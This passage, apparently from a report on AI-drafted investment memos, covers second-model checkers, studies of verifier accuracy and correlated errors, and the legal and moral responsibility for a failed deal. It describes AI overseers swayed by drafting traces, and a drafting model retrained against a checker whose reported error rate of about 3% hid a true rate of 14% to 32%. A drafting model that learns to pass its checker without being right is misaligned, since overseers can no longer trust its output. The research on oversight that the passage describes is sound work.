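A fairer test is to give an old memo, and the documents as they stood on the day of the decision, to someone who doesn't know how the deal turned out. That person lists the claims they would have challenged, and the fund compares the list with the original reviewer's comments. Everyone at a small fund knows how its deals turned out, so the fund may have to pay an outside accountant to do the reading.

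## Using a second model to check the first

Tom Reilly's review costs the fund $300 an hour, while a model can read the same memo and its sources for a few cents, so the fund may want a second model to check the draft before Reilly does, or instead of him. How far the fund can rely on that check depends on the task. Version 3 of the memo, which bases its price on an "adjusted EBITDA" of $14.0m, illustrates how four possible tasks differ.

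| Task | Example of an instruction | Would it have exposed the $14.0m? |
|---|---|---|
| Test support | "Does page 11 of the management presentation support this claim?" | No, because page 11 does give $14.0m |
| Compare figures | "Do the memo's figures agree with each other and with the accounts?" | Probably, because the memo also gave a margin of 15.0%, which implies $12.6m |
| Look for omissions | "What in the accounts would change how a reader takes this memo?" | Only if the model receives the notes showing restructuring costs in all three years |
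| Argue against the thesis | "Make the case for refusing this deal" | Perhaps, if the model questions the word "adjusted" |

Recent studies have measured the first two tasks on financial text, but there is less evidence on the other two. Lee and colleagues' auditor looked for omissions in rival summaries, but they measured how often decisions flipped, not how many omissions it found. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) covers arguing against a thesis, but it reports only one researcher's experience of having a second model challenge claims in economic theory. Some of the objections were mistaken or would have made the claims needlessly general, so the researcher treated each one as a lead to check. A claim that held up could still be wrong, because both models might miss the same flawed step.

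### Accuracy on financial figures

*VeriFin* (Hall, Shome and Eiers, 2026) tested several checkers on numerical questions about company filings, each paired with another model's answer. The simplest checker was a model that read the question, the evidence and the answer, then accepted or rejected the answer. On 600 questions answered by Qwen3-30B, a mid-sized model, it accepted 87 wrong answers, more than a third of the total, and rejected over half of the right ones. FinDVer, a method in which a model decides whether retrieved passages support a claim, accepted 34 wrong answers and rejected roughly three in ten of the right ones.

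When a stronger model, GPT-5.5, wrote the answers, the simple checker judged 86.6% of the answers to 67 questions from another set correctly. The reported figures imply that it accepted 66 of the 67 answers, including nine wrong ones, and rejected one. A program that accepted every answer without reading it would have scored about 85%. The implied total of ten wrong answers is doubtful, since FinDVer reportedly accepted 12 wrong answers from the same set, but a higher total would only make the simple checker look worse.

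In Hall and colleagues' own system, a model proposes which figures and formula a question needs. Ordinary software then looks up the figures in the machine-readable tags on American company filings and decides whether to accept the answer. The system accepted no answer known to be wrong in any test, though it gave no verdict on about 30% of those 67 questions. The manufacturer is private, so its accounts probably have no such tags, and the fund would have to add them before using this method.

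A model asked to compare figures across a whole set of accounts may also report errors that aren't there. *FinVerBench* (Panda, 2026) gave 14 models the financial statements of large American companies and asked whether the numbers were consistent. Of the 105 sets of statements, 43 were sound and 62 contained one altered figure. Nine of the models flagged at least 95% of the sound sets as wrong. Seven of those nine flagged all 105 sets, so they caught every altered set without distinguishing it from the sound ones.

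The models' arithmetic was usually correct. For Cisco, GPT-4.1 added cash, receivables and inventory to get $18.2 billion, and objected that this didn't match total current assets of $35.0 billion. The two figures differed because the statement didn't list the other current assets. The prompt may have encouraged such objections, since it gave the models a checklist of simplified sums. It was the only prompt that Panda tested on all the models.

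The best model, Claude Sonnet 4, at first classified all 105 statements correctly. But some altered figures had decimals in statements that otherwise used whole millions. After Panda rounded those figures, the model caught 79% of the altered statements and still raised no false alarms. Two newer Claude models had flagged every sound statement, so a fund can't assume that a newer model will be a better checker.

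A better drafting model can also make errors that are harder for the checker to catch. In *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) used the same inexpensive checker on different models' solutions to school mathematics problems. The checker accepted 12% of the smallest model's wrong answers and 55% of a much larger one's, apparently because the larger model's mistakes were subtler. Suppose a fund's new drafting model makes four errors per hundred claims instead of ten. If the checker's miss rate rose from 12% to 55%, an average of 2.2 errors per hundred claims would go undetected instead of 1.2.

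Stronger checking models missed only 5% to 9% of wrong answers on harder problems. One of them, GPT-4.1, rejected 46% of answers when only 39% were wrong. These results come from single runs in mathematics, so the overall pattern matters more than the exact rates.

### When the draft comes with an account of how it was checked

Drafting systems can attach a trace to their work, describing the steps they claim to have taken. A statement such as "I compared every figure with the accounts" might make a checking model less careful, or it might give the model more claims to doubt. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested how traces affected five models acting as overseers. The 19 "compliance tasks" were restaurant recommendations that had to meet several criteria, such as price, food and service. Each overseer saw the request, the candidates, extracts from real customer reviews,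 and a recommendation that was either correct or broke one criterion.

The researchers varied only the trace and whether the review extracts named the restaurant they described. The trace was either absent, a four-step summary, a detailed walkthrough, or a walkthrough with an added claim to have re-examined one particular criterion. When the recommendation was wrong, it failed to meet that criterion. Three runs of each combination produced 4,560 judgments, of which 4,551 were usable.

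To separate an overseer's skill from its suspicion, Chen and colleagues used signal detection theory. A hit is the rejection of a flawed recommendation, and a false alarm is the rejection of a sound one. Sensitivity measures how well the overseer tells flawed from sound work. The decision criterion measures how readily it rejects, with a more negative value meaning that it needs less evidence of a problem:

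sensitivity = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

criterion = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. It is 0 for 50%, about 1 for 84%, −1 for 16% and 2 for 98%. A checker with 84% hits and 16% false alarms has a sensitivity of 2 and a criterion of 0. A second checker with 98% hits and 50% false alarms also has a sensitivity of about 2, but its criterion is −1. Both tell good work from bad equally well, but if half the work is flawed, the first is right 84% of the time and the second 74%.

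All five overseers had a hit rate of at least 99.3% at every level of detail, so the elaborate traces didn't make them credulous. False alarms did rise with the elaborate traces, most sharply in three of the models.

| Overseer | Unnamed reviews, no trace | Unnamed reviews, fullest trace | Named reviews, no trace | Named reviews, fullest trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 58% | 96% | 25% | 65% |
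| MiniMax M2.5 | 53% | 75% | 26% | 54% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37% | 58% | 5% | 30% |

The other two overseers, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, changed much less. Across all five overseers, with unnamed reviews, accuracy fell from 80% with no trace to 70% with the detailed walkthrough. Sensitivity hardly changed, but the criterion moved from −0.94 to −1.59.

When the reviews didn't name the restaurant, about 60% of the wrong rejections came with the explanation that the overseer couldn't tell which restaurant an extract described. That explanation disappeared when the restaurant was named. A fund can likewise label every passage it sends to a checker with the company, period and document. In many of the remaining wrong rejections, the overseer treated the restaurant as having failed a criterion because no review confirmed that it met it. Confidence scores didn't help identify mistakes by the worst overseer,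 Qwen, which reported an average confidence of 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and 94.9 when it rightly accepted one.

In this experiment, the overseer always had the review that exposed the error. A memo's checker may not have the page it needs, and a trace might then do more to hide the error. The bank assistant's expired referral offer, described earlier, had the opposite result, with one checking model approving it far more often after seeing the assistant's reasoning. In both cases, the precaution is to remove the trace, or cut it to a summary, before the checker reads the draft, as Chen and colleagues also suggest.

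False alarms also cost much less than missed errors on a large deal. At the pooled rates for unnamed reviews, a checker reading the 116 sound claims in version 3 would wrongly flag about 45 with no trace and 70 with a detailed one. If Reilly needs two minutes to dismiss each flag, dismissing the extra 25 would cost the fund about $250, compared with $5.6m for the wrong EBITDA. The greater danger is that he would stop reading the flags carefully after the first thirty.

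### Checking the prompt before the draft exists

A second model can also check the prompt given to the first. In the framing study mentioned earlier, CFA Institute sent 900 prompts to each of nine OpenAI models, covering ten investment scenarios such as credit defaults, concentration risk and stress tests. Positive or negative wording changed the models' evaluations most strongly and consistently for client retention and drawdowns (falls in an investment's value from its peak).

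Adding a definition of framing bias to the prompt did little to reduce the bias. The bias fell most when a person rewrote the prompt to include both the positive and the negative view. A separate model that detected and restructured biased prompts worked in most cases and was faster than the person, but it did not outperform them.

A likely explanation is that a warning leaves the slanted wording in place, while rewriting removes it. If a prompt states only that the manufacturer kept 90% of its customers, the drafting model has just the favourable framing, even if the prompt also warns about bias. Changing the statement to "It kept 90% of its customers and lost 10%" gives the model both framings. A person may also know which unfavourable fact belongs beside a favourable one, whereas a detection model working from the prompt alone would have to guess. The study didn't test this explanation.

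A fund can have a person write the balanced wording once for its standard memo prompt, and use a detection model for the questions analysts type during a deal. Neither would correct for a seller putting only favourable documents in the data room.

### Errors that both models miss

Suppose the drafting model has made an error, and each of two checkers misses 20% of such errors. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. If they always miss the same errors, both miss 20%, and the second checker adds nothing. Between these extremes, the result depends on the correlation r between their misses, which is 0 for independence and 1 for full dependence:

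share missed by both = 0.2² + r × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.04 + 0.16r

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured such correlations on a task close to citation checking. Nine models from seven families decided whether one short text supported another, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39. At that correlation, the formula gives about 10% missed by both checkers, two and a half times the figure for independent checkers.

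All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. When all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. Kohli estimates that the panel was equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2 independent judges. The texts were in everyday English and people disagree about many of them, so the correlation could be lower on a set of accounts.

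Shared errors are also common in other measurements, though the amount varies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, and changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate the shared errors.

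The choice of the second model still matters. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) reports scores for how often two models give the same wrong answer, ranging from 0.021 for one pair to 0.465 for another. A fund should compare candidates on its own documents, because models with different brand names can still make the same errors.

A majority vote among models can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, although with 15 models some of that is luck. Disagreement between models is therefore more useful as a sign that a person should open the source than as something to settle by vote.

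Agreement between models is even weaker evidence for estimates and inferences. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. If three models all expect the manufacturer's growth to continue, the committee learns little more than it would from one.

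### What to delegate

On the evidence so far, a checker's flag is worth following up, but the absence of a flag does not clear a claim.

| Work | A checking model can | A person should still |
|---|---|---|
| Citations | Open every cited passage and mark claims that look unsupported | Read the source of every decisive claim, and judge whether it is the right source |
| Figures | Find every use of a number and list mismatches, with code doing the sums | Choose the measure, such as reported or adjusted EBITDA, and decide whether a mismatch is an error |
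| Omissions | Search the data room for listed terms and suggest missing topics | Draw up the list, and decide whether the memo leaves out anything that matters |
| Opposite case | Draft objections | Decide which ones matter, and whether the price allows for them |

For the memo on the manufacturer, the checker should supplement Reilly's review. Having it compare the figures with the data room in his place would save just under three hours of his work, or less than $900. Anna Brandt can run the checker first and deal with its flags. Reilly should see the flags only after he has finished his own review, or he may concentrate on what the model has already checked.

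The bank with 200 small-business memos, ten of them faulty, has more to gain. Suppose the checker flags 80% of the faulty memos and 40% of the sound ones. It then flags 84 memos, 8 faulty and 76 sound, and misses two faulty ones. Reviewing each flagged memo for half an hour costs $12,600, compared with $30,000 for all 200. Fewer than one in ten flagged memos has an error, so the reviewers need to know that most flags will be false.

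The bank has to measure the checking model's hit rate and false-alarm rate itself. Planted errors are a fair test of human reviewers, but they can make a checking model look better than it is. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) argues that a checker can do well on random errors and still miss the ones the drafting model tends to make, so the test has to use the drafting model's own errors, which the bank can take from past reviews. Reilly found four in version 3, and a year of memos might supply enough for a rough hit rate. The claims he confirmed can be used to measure the false-alarm rate. The bank needs to repeat the test when either model changes.

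The checker's own reports can't replace this test. Rajput and colleagues repeatedly retrained the drafting model on corrections of the answers the checker had rejected. Throughout the experiment, about 3% of the delivered answers were wrong by the checker's count, but the true figure ranged from 14% to 32%. To notice such a gap, someone has to compare a random sample of the claims the checker passed with their sources.

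## Who answers when the decision goes wrong

Suppose the outside accountants never confirmed that the manufacturer's $1.4m cost was a one-off. The memo should have gone back to Tom Reilly, but someone left it on the committee's agenda for 12 March. The committee approved the deal and the fund paid $40.3m. The cost came back the following year, so the fund had overpaid by $5.6m. A year later the largest customer left on 90 days' notice, which the memo had not said it could do. The company could not repay its lenders and failed, and the stake is now worthless.

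The fund has lost $40.3m, but how much of that loss the memo caused depends on what the committee would have done with a correct memo. If the committee would still have bought the stake at $34.7m, the fund would have lost that money anyway, and the mistake over the cost accounts for only $5.6m. If it would have refused the deal on learning about the customer's notice period, the memo arguably caused the whole loss. The House of Lords faced a similar question in 1996 in SAAMCO, an English case about negligent property valuations. It held the valuers liable only for the loss that came from the valuations being wrong, and left the lenders to bear the loss from the later fall in the property market.

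The fund would probably claim against the seller first, because purchase agreements usually contain warranties about the accounts. That claim may well fail, because sellers normally exclude anything they have disclosed, and both the cost and the customer's contract were in the data room.

### The people, the firm and the vendor

| Who | What they owed, and to whom | Evidence that would help | Evidence that would harm |
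|---|---|---|---|
| Anna Brandt, analyst | Careful and honest work, to her employer | Her note of the two leases that the system could not read | A log showing that she opened the page with the notice period and left it out |
| Tom Reilly, reviewer | The checks in his statement, to his employer and the committee | His record of the open cost, and his dissent on the price | No sign that he searched the data room for omissions |
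| The committee | An informed decision on behalf of the firm, for the benefit of the fund | Minutes with questions about the cost and the customers | Minutes that record an approval and no discussion of the open condition |
| The firm that manages the fund | Care and loyalty, to the fund | A depth of review set before drafting, and tests of its reviewers | Reviewers with too little time, or failed tests that nobody acted on |
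| The model vendor | Whatever the contract promises, to the firm | Clear warnings about the system's limits | A fault that it knew about and did not report to customers |

The saved drafts matter most for Brandt, who rewrote the section on customers. If the model's first draft also lacked the notice period, she failed to catch the omission. If the first draft mentioned it and she cut it, she would have to explain why, and the model would have little to do with the failure.

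Reilly signed a statement that he had compared 86 facts and calculated figures with the data room, and he had. The omitted clause was not among them. He also told the committee that he had not spoken to customers. If the firm's instructions required him to search for omissions, he failed to do part of his job. Otherwise, the instructions were incomplete.

Carol Webb, the approver, released the memo subject to a condition. She named the accountants and a deadline in the condition, but didn't name anyone at the fund who had to take the memo off the agenda if the deadline passed. The committee could see that the condition was still open when it voted. On this evidence, Webb and the committee bear more responsibility than Brandt or Reilly, although the two juniors did most of the work on the document.

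### What the firm owed the fund

Under American law, the company that manages a fund is its investment adviser. The SEC's *Commission Interpretation Regarding Standard of Conduct for Investment Advisers* (2019) describes a fiduciary duty with two parts, care and loyalty. The duty also binds advisers that are exempt from registration and those that give advice through software.

Under the duty of care, an adviser must reasonably believe that its advice is in the client's best interest. To form that belief, it must investigate well enough to avoid relying on "materially inaccurate or incomplete information". The memo's account of the customers was incomplete, although no sentence in it was false. Using a model to write the draft is not a breach by itself, but the whole investigation, including the work on the draft, would have to be reasonable. A firm that had the contract in its data room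 would struggle to argue that the information was unavailable.

The SEC can prove a violation of one of the two main antifraud provisions by showing simple negligence, though the other requires intent to mislead or something close to it. The SEC cites its case against Larry Grossman, a principal of an advisory firm, as an example of action it has taken over recommendations that nobody had properly investigated.

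The duty of loyalty requires an adviser to eliminate conflicts of interest, including those that might unconsciously bias its advice, or to disclose them fully enough for the client to give informed consent. A deal team whose bonuses depend on closing has such a conflict. A firm that replaced its reviewers with a cheap model and kept the savings might have one too, though nobody seems to have tested that argument. The SEC also says that disclosure and consent do not by themselves satisfy the duty to act in the client's best interest.

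A contract can shape these duties but cannot waive them. A private fund's agreement may narrowly define the adviser's duties, and Mondaq's *Applying the SEC Investment Adviser Conduct Standards to Private Funds* notes that sophisticated clients may warrant a lighter duty than ordinary savers. But the SEC considers it inconsistent with the law for a contract to declare that the adviser is not a fiduciary, however sophisticated the client. The duty also continues after the purchase. An adviser with an ongoing relationship and a regular fee based on assets has a fairly extensive duty to monitor, so someone should have gone back to the memo when the $1.4m cost recurred.

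The fund's investors are in a weaker position than the SEC. In *Goldstein v. SEC* (2006), a federal appeals court held that an adviser's client is the fund itself. In *Transamerica v. Lewis* (1979), the Supreme Court held that private parties can use the Advisers Act to cancel an advisory contract and recover fees, but not to claim damages. Investors therefore depend mainly on state law and the partnership agreement. Delaware, where many American funds are formed, lets such an agreement remove most fiduciary duties, and many agreements excuse the manager for anything short of gross negligence. A missed clause may be ordinary carelessness, which such terms would excuse, but it is harder to describe a vote on a memo that carried an unmet condition that way.

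The firm's statements to its investors could be easier to challenge. A separate SEC rule, 206(4)-8, forbids advisers from making false or misleading statements to investors in a fund, and negligence is again enough to violate it. If the firm's brochure promised that an independent reviewer would clear every AI-drafted memo before it reached the committee, the 12 March agenda would be evidence that the promise was false.

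### Supervision and certification at broker-dealers

If an investment bank had helped to sell the manufacturer, its staff would have worked under FINRA's *3110. Supervision*. The rule requires each member firm to run a supervisory system reasonably designed to achieve compliance, and the firm keeps final responsibility for it. Supervisors may not supervise their own work, report to the people they supervise, or have their pay set by those people. A firm too small to meet these conditions must document why it can't and how it oversees its supervisors instead.

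When a firm reviews correspondence and internal messages, FINRA requires a record of the reviewer, the item, the date, and what the firm did about any significant regulatory issue. "Merely opening a communication is not sufficient review," according to the rule's supplementary material. Supervisors may delegate parts of the work but remain responsible for it. The rule does not mention delegating to software, but a supervisor who hands a task to a model is presumably no less responsible than one who hands it to a colleague.

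*FINRA's GenAI Playbook*, the law firm Baker Donelson's reading of FINRA's 2026 report, also concludes, in the firm's words rather than FINRA's, that "The AI did it" will not be a defence.

The SEC's *Regulation Analyst Certification* requires a broker-dealer's research report to include the analyst's certification that the views in it accurately reflect her personal views, and a disclosure about pay connected to those views. The analyst certifies that she believes the views, not that the report is accurate. She could honestly certify a forecast that turns out to be wrong if she believed it. Certifying a forecast that a model wrote and she never considered would be a problem even if it were correct, because the view would not be hers. According to FindLaw's *SEC Adopts Final Rule Relating to Analyst Certification*, junior analysts who help prepare a report but are not primarily responsible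 for its content do not have to certify.

The SEC has rarely used this rule. When it brought a case against former Deutsche Bank analyst Charles Grom, who settled without admitting or denying the findings, Compliance Week described the previous 13 years as extremely quiet. Proving what an analyst privately believed is hard. Saved prompts might make it easier, since an analyst who asks a model to "find reasons to keep the buy rating" has left evidence of her doubts.

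### Warning signs in BarChris and WorldCom

The most detailed American case law on careless checking comes from public offerings of securities. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, the banks that underwrite an offering are liable for material false statements in the registration statement, the document that investors receive, unless they prove a defence. For parts certified by an expert, such as an auditor, the banks must show that they had no reasonable ground to doubt the content. For everything else, they must also show that they investigated reasonably. Reasonableness is judged by what a prudent person would do with their own property.

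In the 1968 *BarChris* case, the underwriters had asked management questions and received satisfactory answers. The judge held that this was not an investigation, because they had made almost no attempt to verify the answers. In *Feit*, another judge wrote that underwriters "must play devil's advocate" and found that the underwriters in that case had barely done enough.

*In Re WorldCom, Inc. Securities Litigation* (Cote, 2004), a federal court decision in New York, applied these ideas to a much larger collapse. It concerned two bond offerings by the telephone company WorldCom, which later made about $76 billion of adjustments to its accounts. WorldCom's largest expense was paying other companies to carry its traffic. In April 2001, without the auditor's knowledge, a manager had $771 million of this expense booked as "prepaid capacity", which made a cost look like an asset. The underwriters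 argued that they were entitled to rely on the audited accounts, and on the auditor's "comfort letters" for the unaudited ones.

Cote refused to end the case on that basis. WorldCom's reported expense was much lower, as a share of revenue, than that of its two closest competitors. A jury could find that this gap was a warning sign that called for inquiry, even though an auditor had approved the figures and anyone could have made the comparison. For the unaudited accounts, the comfort letters were important evidence but could not by themselves prove a reasonable investigation. The investors also pointed out that the banks had downgraded WorldCom in their internal credit ratings and taken steps to limit their own exposure to it.

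The judge did not treat every uncomfortable fact as a warning. The banks knew that the chief executive's fortune depended on WorldCom's share price, but this did not oblige them to doubt the audited accounts without some reason to think him untrustworthy. She did not find the banks liable and left it to a jury to decide whether they had been diligent enough. Citigroup had already settled for $2.575 billion by then.

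Cote also rejected the argument that an investigation would have found nothing anyway, which a fund might be tempted to use as an excuse. Underwriters who do not investigate lose the defence, since nobody can know what they would have found. Underwriters who investigate properly keep the defence even if they miss a fraud. But if an investor sued the fund's manager for damages, it would normally matter whether a better review would have changed the result.

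None of this law applies directly to the purchase of the manufacturer, because it involved no public offering. But a judge or arbitrator deciding whether the fund's review was reasonable could use the same reasoning. The unconfirmed cost was a warning sign, and Reilly had made a note of it. The seller's wish for a high price would probably not be a warning sign by itself.

Checking models complicate this because every flag they raise stays in the log. At the rates measured earlier, a checker might wrongly flag dozens of sound claims in one memo. If a reviewer dismisses a flag that later proves correct, the log shows that the firm had notice of the problem. Reviewers should therefore record why they dismiss each flag, even if the reason is only "checked, accounts page 9".

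| Law | Whom it binds | Does it reach the memo on the manufacturer? |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser's duties of care and loyalty | Investment advisers, including exempt ones | Yes, through the decision that the firm based on it |
| FINRA Rule 3110 | Broker-dealers that belong to FINRA | No, but it would reach the work of a bank that advised the seller |
| Regulation AC | Broker-dealers' research reports and the analysts who write them | No, because the memo is internal and no broker-dealer published it |
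| Section 11 | Underwriters, directors and others involved in registered offerings | No, except as an analogy |

### Enforcement so far

No public enforcement action or judgment over an investment analysis drafted by a language model has come to light, and Baker Donelson's article cites none. This finding is tentative because it is not based on a full search of court records, and disputes between funds and their investors often go to private arbitration.

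The closest cases concern other kinds of failure. In March 2024 the SEC settled for $400,000 in total with two advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, that had exaggerated their use of AI. In January 2025 it settled with the quantitative fund manager Two Sigma, whose staff had found weaknesses in its investment models years before the firm dealt with them. Two Sigma paid $90m in penalties and repaid $165m to the funds and accounts affected. Its models were not language models, but the complaint was that the firm took years to fix known problems, and a complaint about the open condition in the memo would be similar.

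In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two lawyers blamed ChatGPT after filing a brief with court decisions it had invented. A federal judge in New York fined them and their firm $5,000. He saw nothing improper in using AI for help, but based the penalty on the lawyers' duty to ensure their filings were accurate. No comparable rule makes the person who signs an internal investment memo responsible for its accuracy, so the investment firm has to create one.

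### Rules outside the United States

British law goes further in holding named people responsible. Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which has covered fund managers since December 2019, each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in that person's area, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) can act against the manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. The FCA has to prove that failure. Legislators had first planned to make managers prove they had taken reasonable steps, but dropped the idea before the regime began.

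Conduct rules also require most other staff to work with due skill, care and diligence. At a British firm, the regulator could therefore question Brandt and Reilly directly as well as their superiors. The FCA would need to find a failure in the firm's systems or conduct, because a bad investment is not in itself a breach. The senior manager's best evidence would be records of steps taken before the loss, such as testing reviewers and acting on the results.

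The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates securities regulators in the European Union, published a statement on AI in retail investment services in May 2024. Under the statement, a firm's management body is responsible for decisions, whether people or AI tools make them. The statement also covers staff who use public chatbots without management's approval, so a firm could not avoid responsibility by saying it didn't know. However, it concerns services to retail clients, so a private fund for institutions falls outside its main scope.

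Hong Kong's Securities and Futures Commission issued a circular specifically on generative language models in November 2024. The Commission generally treats investment recommendations, advice and research for clients as high-risk uses. For these uses, it expects firms to have a person check the output for factual accuracy before it reaches the user, test how much the output changes with the wording of the prompt, and tell clients that they are dealing with AI. An internal memo is not obviously one of these uses, although one could argue that it is advice to the fund, which is the manager's client. In either case, senior management remains responsible, including for models bought from outside suppliers.

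The Monetary Authority of Singapore took a wider approach in the AI risk guidelines it opened for consultation in November 2025. The draft covers all financial institutions and nearly all kinds of AI. Under it, boards and senior managers oversee the risk, and the firm keeps an inventory of its AI uses and ranks them by impact, complexity and reliance, meaning how far the firm depends on the output. The reliance criterion would count against treating memo drafting as minor. Like the American bank regulators' framework, the guidelines are supervisory expectations and would not give the fund's investors a right to sue.

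The EU's AI Act contains the best-known legal duty of human oversight. Article 14 requires the developers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, and override or stop the system. Under Article 26, the organisations that use such systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

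Most investment memos fall outside the Act's list of high-risk uses. The financial entries cover systems that assess the creditworthiness of natural persons, and systems that assess risk and set prices for individuals in life and health insurance. A memo on buying 40% of a manufacturer falls under neither entry, and nor does a credit memo on a company. A credit memo on a sole trader may be covered, because a sole trader is a natural person. A bank that uses one drafting system for all its small-business loans should therefore check whether any of its borrowers are natural persons.

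The duties for these listed uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending law that came into force in July moved the date to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The postponement does not affect the manufacturer's memo, which is not a listed use.

### What the model vendor owes

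The vendor of a drafting system has no fiduciary relationship with the fund's investors and usually no contact with them. Its obligations come mostly from its contract with the firm. In software contracts, vendors commonly disclaim any promise that the output is accurate, tell the customer to verify it, and cap their liability at the fees paid over the previous year. If the firm paid $120,000 a year, that cap would cover 0.3% of the $40.3m. If it paid by use, a hundred drafts would have cost $151 at the highest price that Luo and colleagues estimated.

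Leaving liability with the firm is fairer than it looks. The vendor cannot know whether a draft will support a $40m purchase or a newsletter, and it would have to charge far more if it insured every decision. The firm is also better placed to catch an error because it has the data room and a reviewer. In this deal, the firm's own log would help the vendor because it records Brandt's rewrite of the section in question.

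The vendor's position is weaker if it caused a problem that the customer could not have found, for example by changing the model without notice or by not disclosing that its software dropped pages from long contracts. A firm is more likely to win terms on these points than a general promise of accuracy. It can ask for notice of model changes and known faults, access to logs after the contract ends, and a higher cap for leaks of confidential data. Cambridge Associates expects fund managers to review how a vendor uses and stores their data in its own AI systems.

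The firm may have no contract with the company that built the model. Many financial products run on one of a few large models, and Baker Donelson warns that vendors often add generative AI to a service without telling customers. The firm would then have to make its claim through the software vendor, which may be small. The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software sold from December 2026 as a product, but it compensates individuals for injury, damaged property and lost data, so it would not cover a fund's investment loss.

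### Whether anyone deserves the blame

Legal liability settles who pays. Philosophers and social scientists disagree about whether anyone deserves the blame when a learning system contributes to harm.

Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that sometimes nobody is responsible for what a machine does. On his account, we hold people responsible for a machine because they know how it will behave and can control it. A machine that learns acquires behaviour that neither its maker nor its operator could have predicted, so neither meets these conditions and it would be unjust to blame them. Society must either give up such machines or accept this gap in responsibility.

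The premise about prediction fits language models well. Nobody at the vendor or the fund decided that the draft would leave out the notice period. But the firm could know that drafts contain errors without predicting that particular omission, and a firm that relies on unchecked drafts takes a known risk. People also stood between the model and the purchase, unlike with a system that trades by itself. Matthias's argument is stronger for the Greek fund's chain of summaries, where an omission could happen at a step that nobody reads, though somebody still chose to build the chain.

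Madeleine Clare Elish worried about the opposite outcome, in which one person gets too much blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compared the human operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator takes the blame for a failure, which protects the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it. Her cases include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France flight 447, in which the autopilot disconnected and suddenly left the pilots to fly by hand. Public accounts stressed the operators' mistakes more than the design that had led to them.

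Elish's case studies show how this can happen, but not how often. They are compatible with Matthias's argument, since people may blame someone who does not deserve it. Reilly is the obvious candidate for such blame because his name is on the review, he is less senior than the committee, and "the reviewer missed it" is a simpler explanation than one involving an agenda, a badly worded condition and a vote.

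Ben Green examined 41 policies for *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require. The requirement then makes matters worse, because it lets an agency adopt a faulty system on the grounds that a person is watching it. He proposed reversing the burden, so that an agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and produce evidence that people can oversee it. The public would then have a say before the algorithm went into use.

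Green wrote about governments, whose algorithms often produce risk scores that officials can't check independently. A reviewer can much more easily check a revenue figure in a memo against the accounts, so Green's pessimism applies only partly to memos. It applies better to their estimates, inferences and omissions. The experiments on reviewers described earlier also give his view some support. A fund can easily adapt his proposal by giving the planted-error test to the person who signs a memo before counting the signature as a safeguard.

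The usual reply to Elish and Green is that whoever signs off on an analysis should have the authority, time and information to review it properly. The American bank regulator's framework and Article 26 of the AI Act both contain versions of this idea. If the firm withholds authority, time or information, responsibility should move to whoever withheld it.

By this standard Reilly had the information and perhaps the time, but he had no authority in practice. His condition required the memo to come back to him, and it went to the committee instead. Much of the responsibility for the $5.6m therefore shifts to Webb and to whoever controlled the agenda. Responsibility for the notice period is harder to assign, because Reilly could have found it. A reviewer who lacks the time for such a search should either record that he did not do it or refuse to sign.

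This reply does not fully answer Green. Even a reviewer with every advantage will probably miss some decisive errors. It is fair to hold that reviewer responsible for doing the review properly, but not for the memo being right. A firm that wants more certainty has to pay for a second reviewer or make a smaller investment.

### What investors ask fund managers

Pension funds, endowments and other investors have started to ask about these arrangements before they commit money to a fund. CFA Institute's *AI Hype Meets Gatekeepers* (2026), which summarizes a panel discussion and gives its author's opinion, not the institute's, ends with a checklist of questions. One is whether the manager can divide its workflow into steps that AI handles and steps that people handle, with documented validation of each. Others cover dependence on a few AI suppliers, how long a new system ran beside the old one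 before the firm relied on it, and who stops an approved tool from drifting into unapproved uses. The last is whether leaders can say who is responsible for AI-assisted decisions "without deflecting to the technology".

Julan Al-Yassin, a panellist from the institute, connected this to its code of ethics, which requires a reasonable basis for any recommendation. He said analysts used to show this by reproducing the result, but a language model may give a different answer each time. He suggested that analysts instead disclose how they used AI and how they validated the output. The article claims that a firm unable to make this disclosure is probably already in breach. That seems too strong for an analyst who checked everything but kept poor notes, though such an analyst would have trouble proving that the checks were done.

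Cambridge Associates asks more about controls over the tools. It looks for approval of each new tool by compliance, legal and IT staff, a current list of permitted tools, blocks on the others, and a yearly statement from every employee that they have followed the policy. It also wants periodic audits of what staff typed in and what the tools produced.

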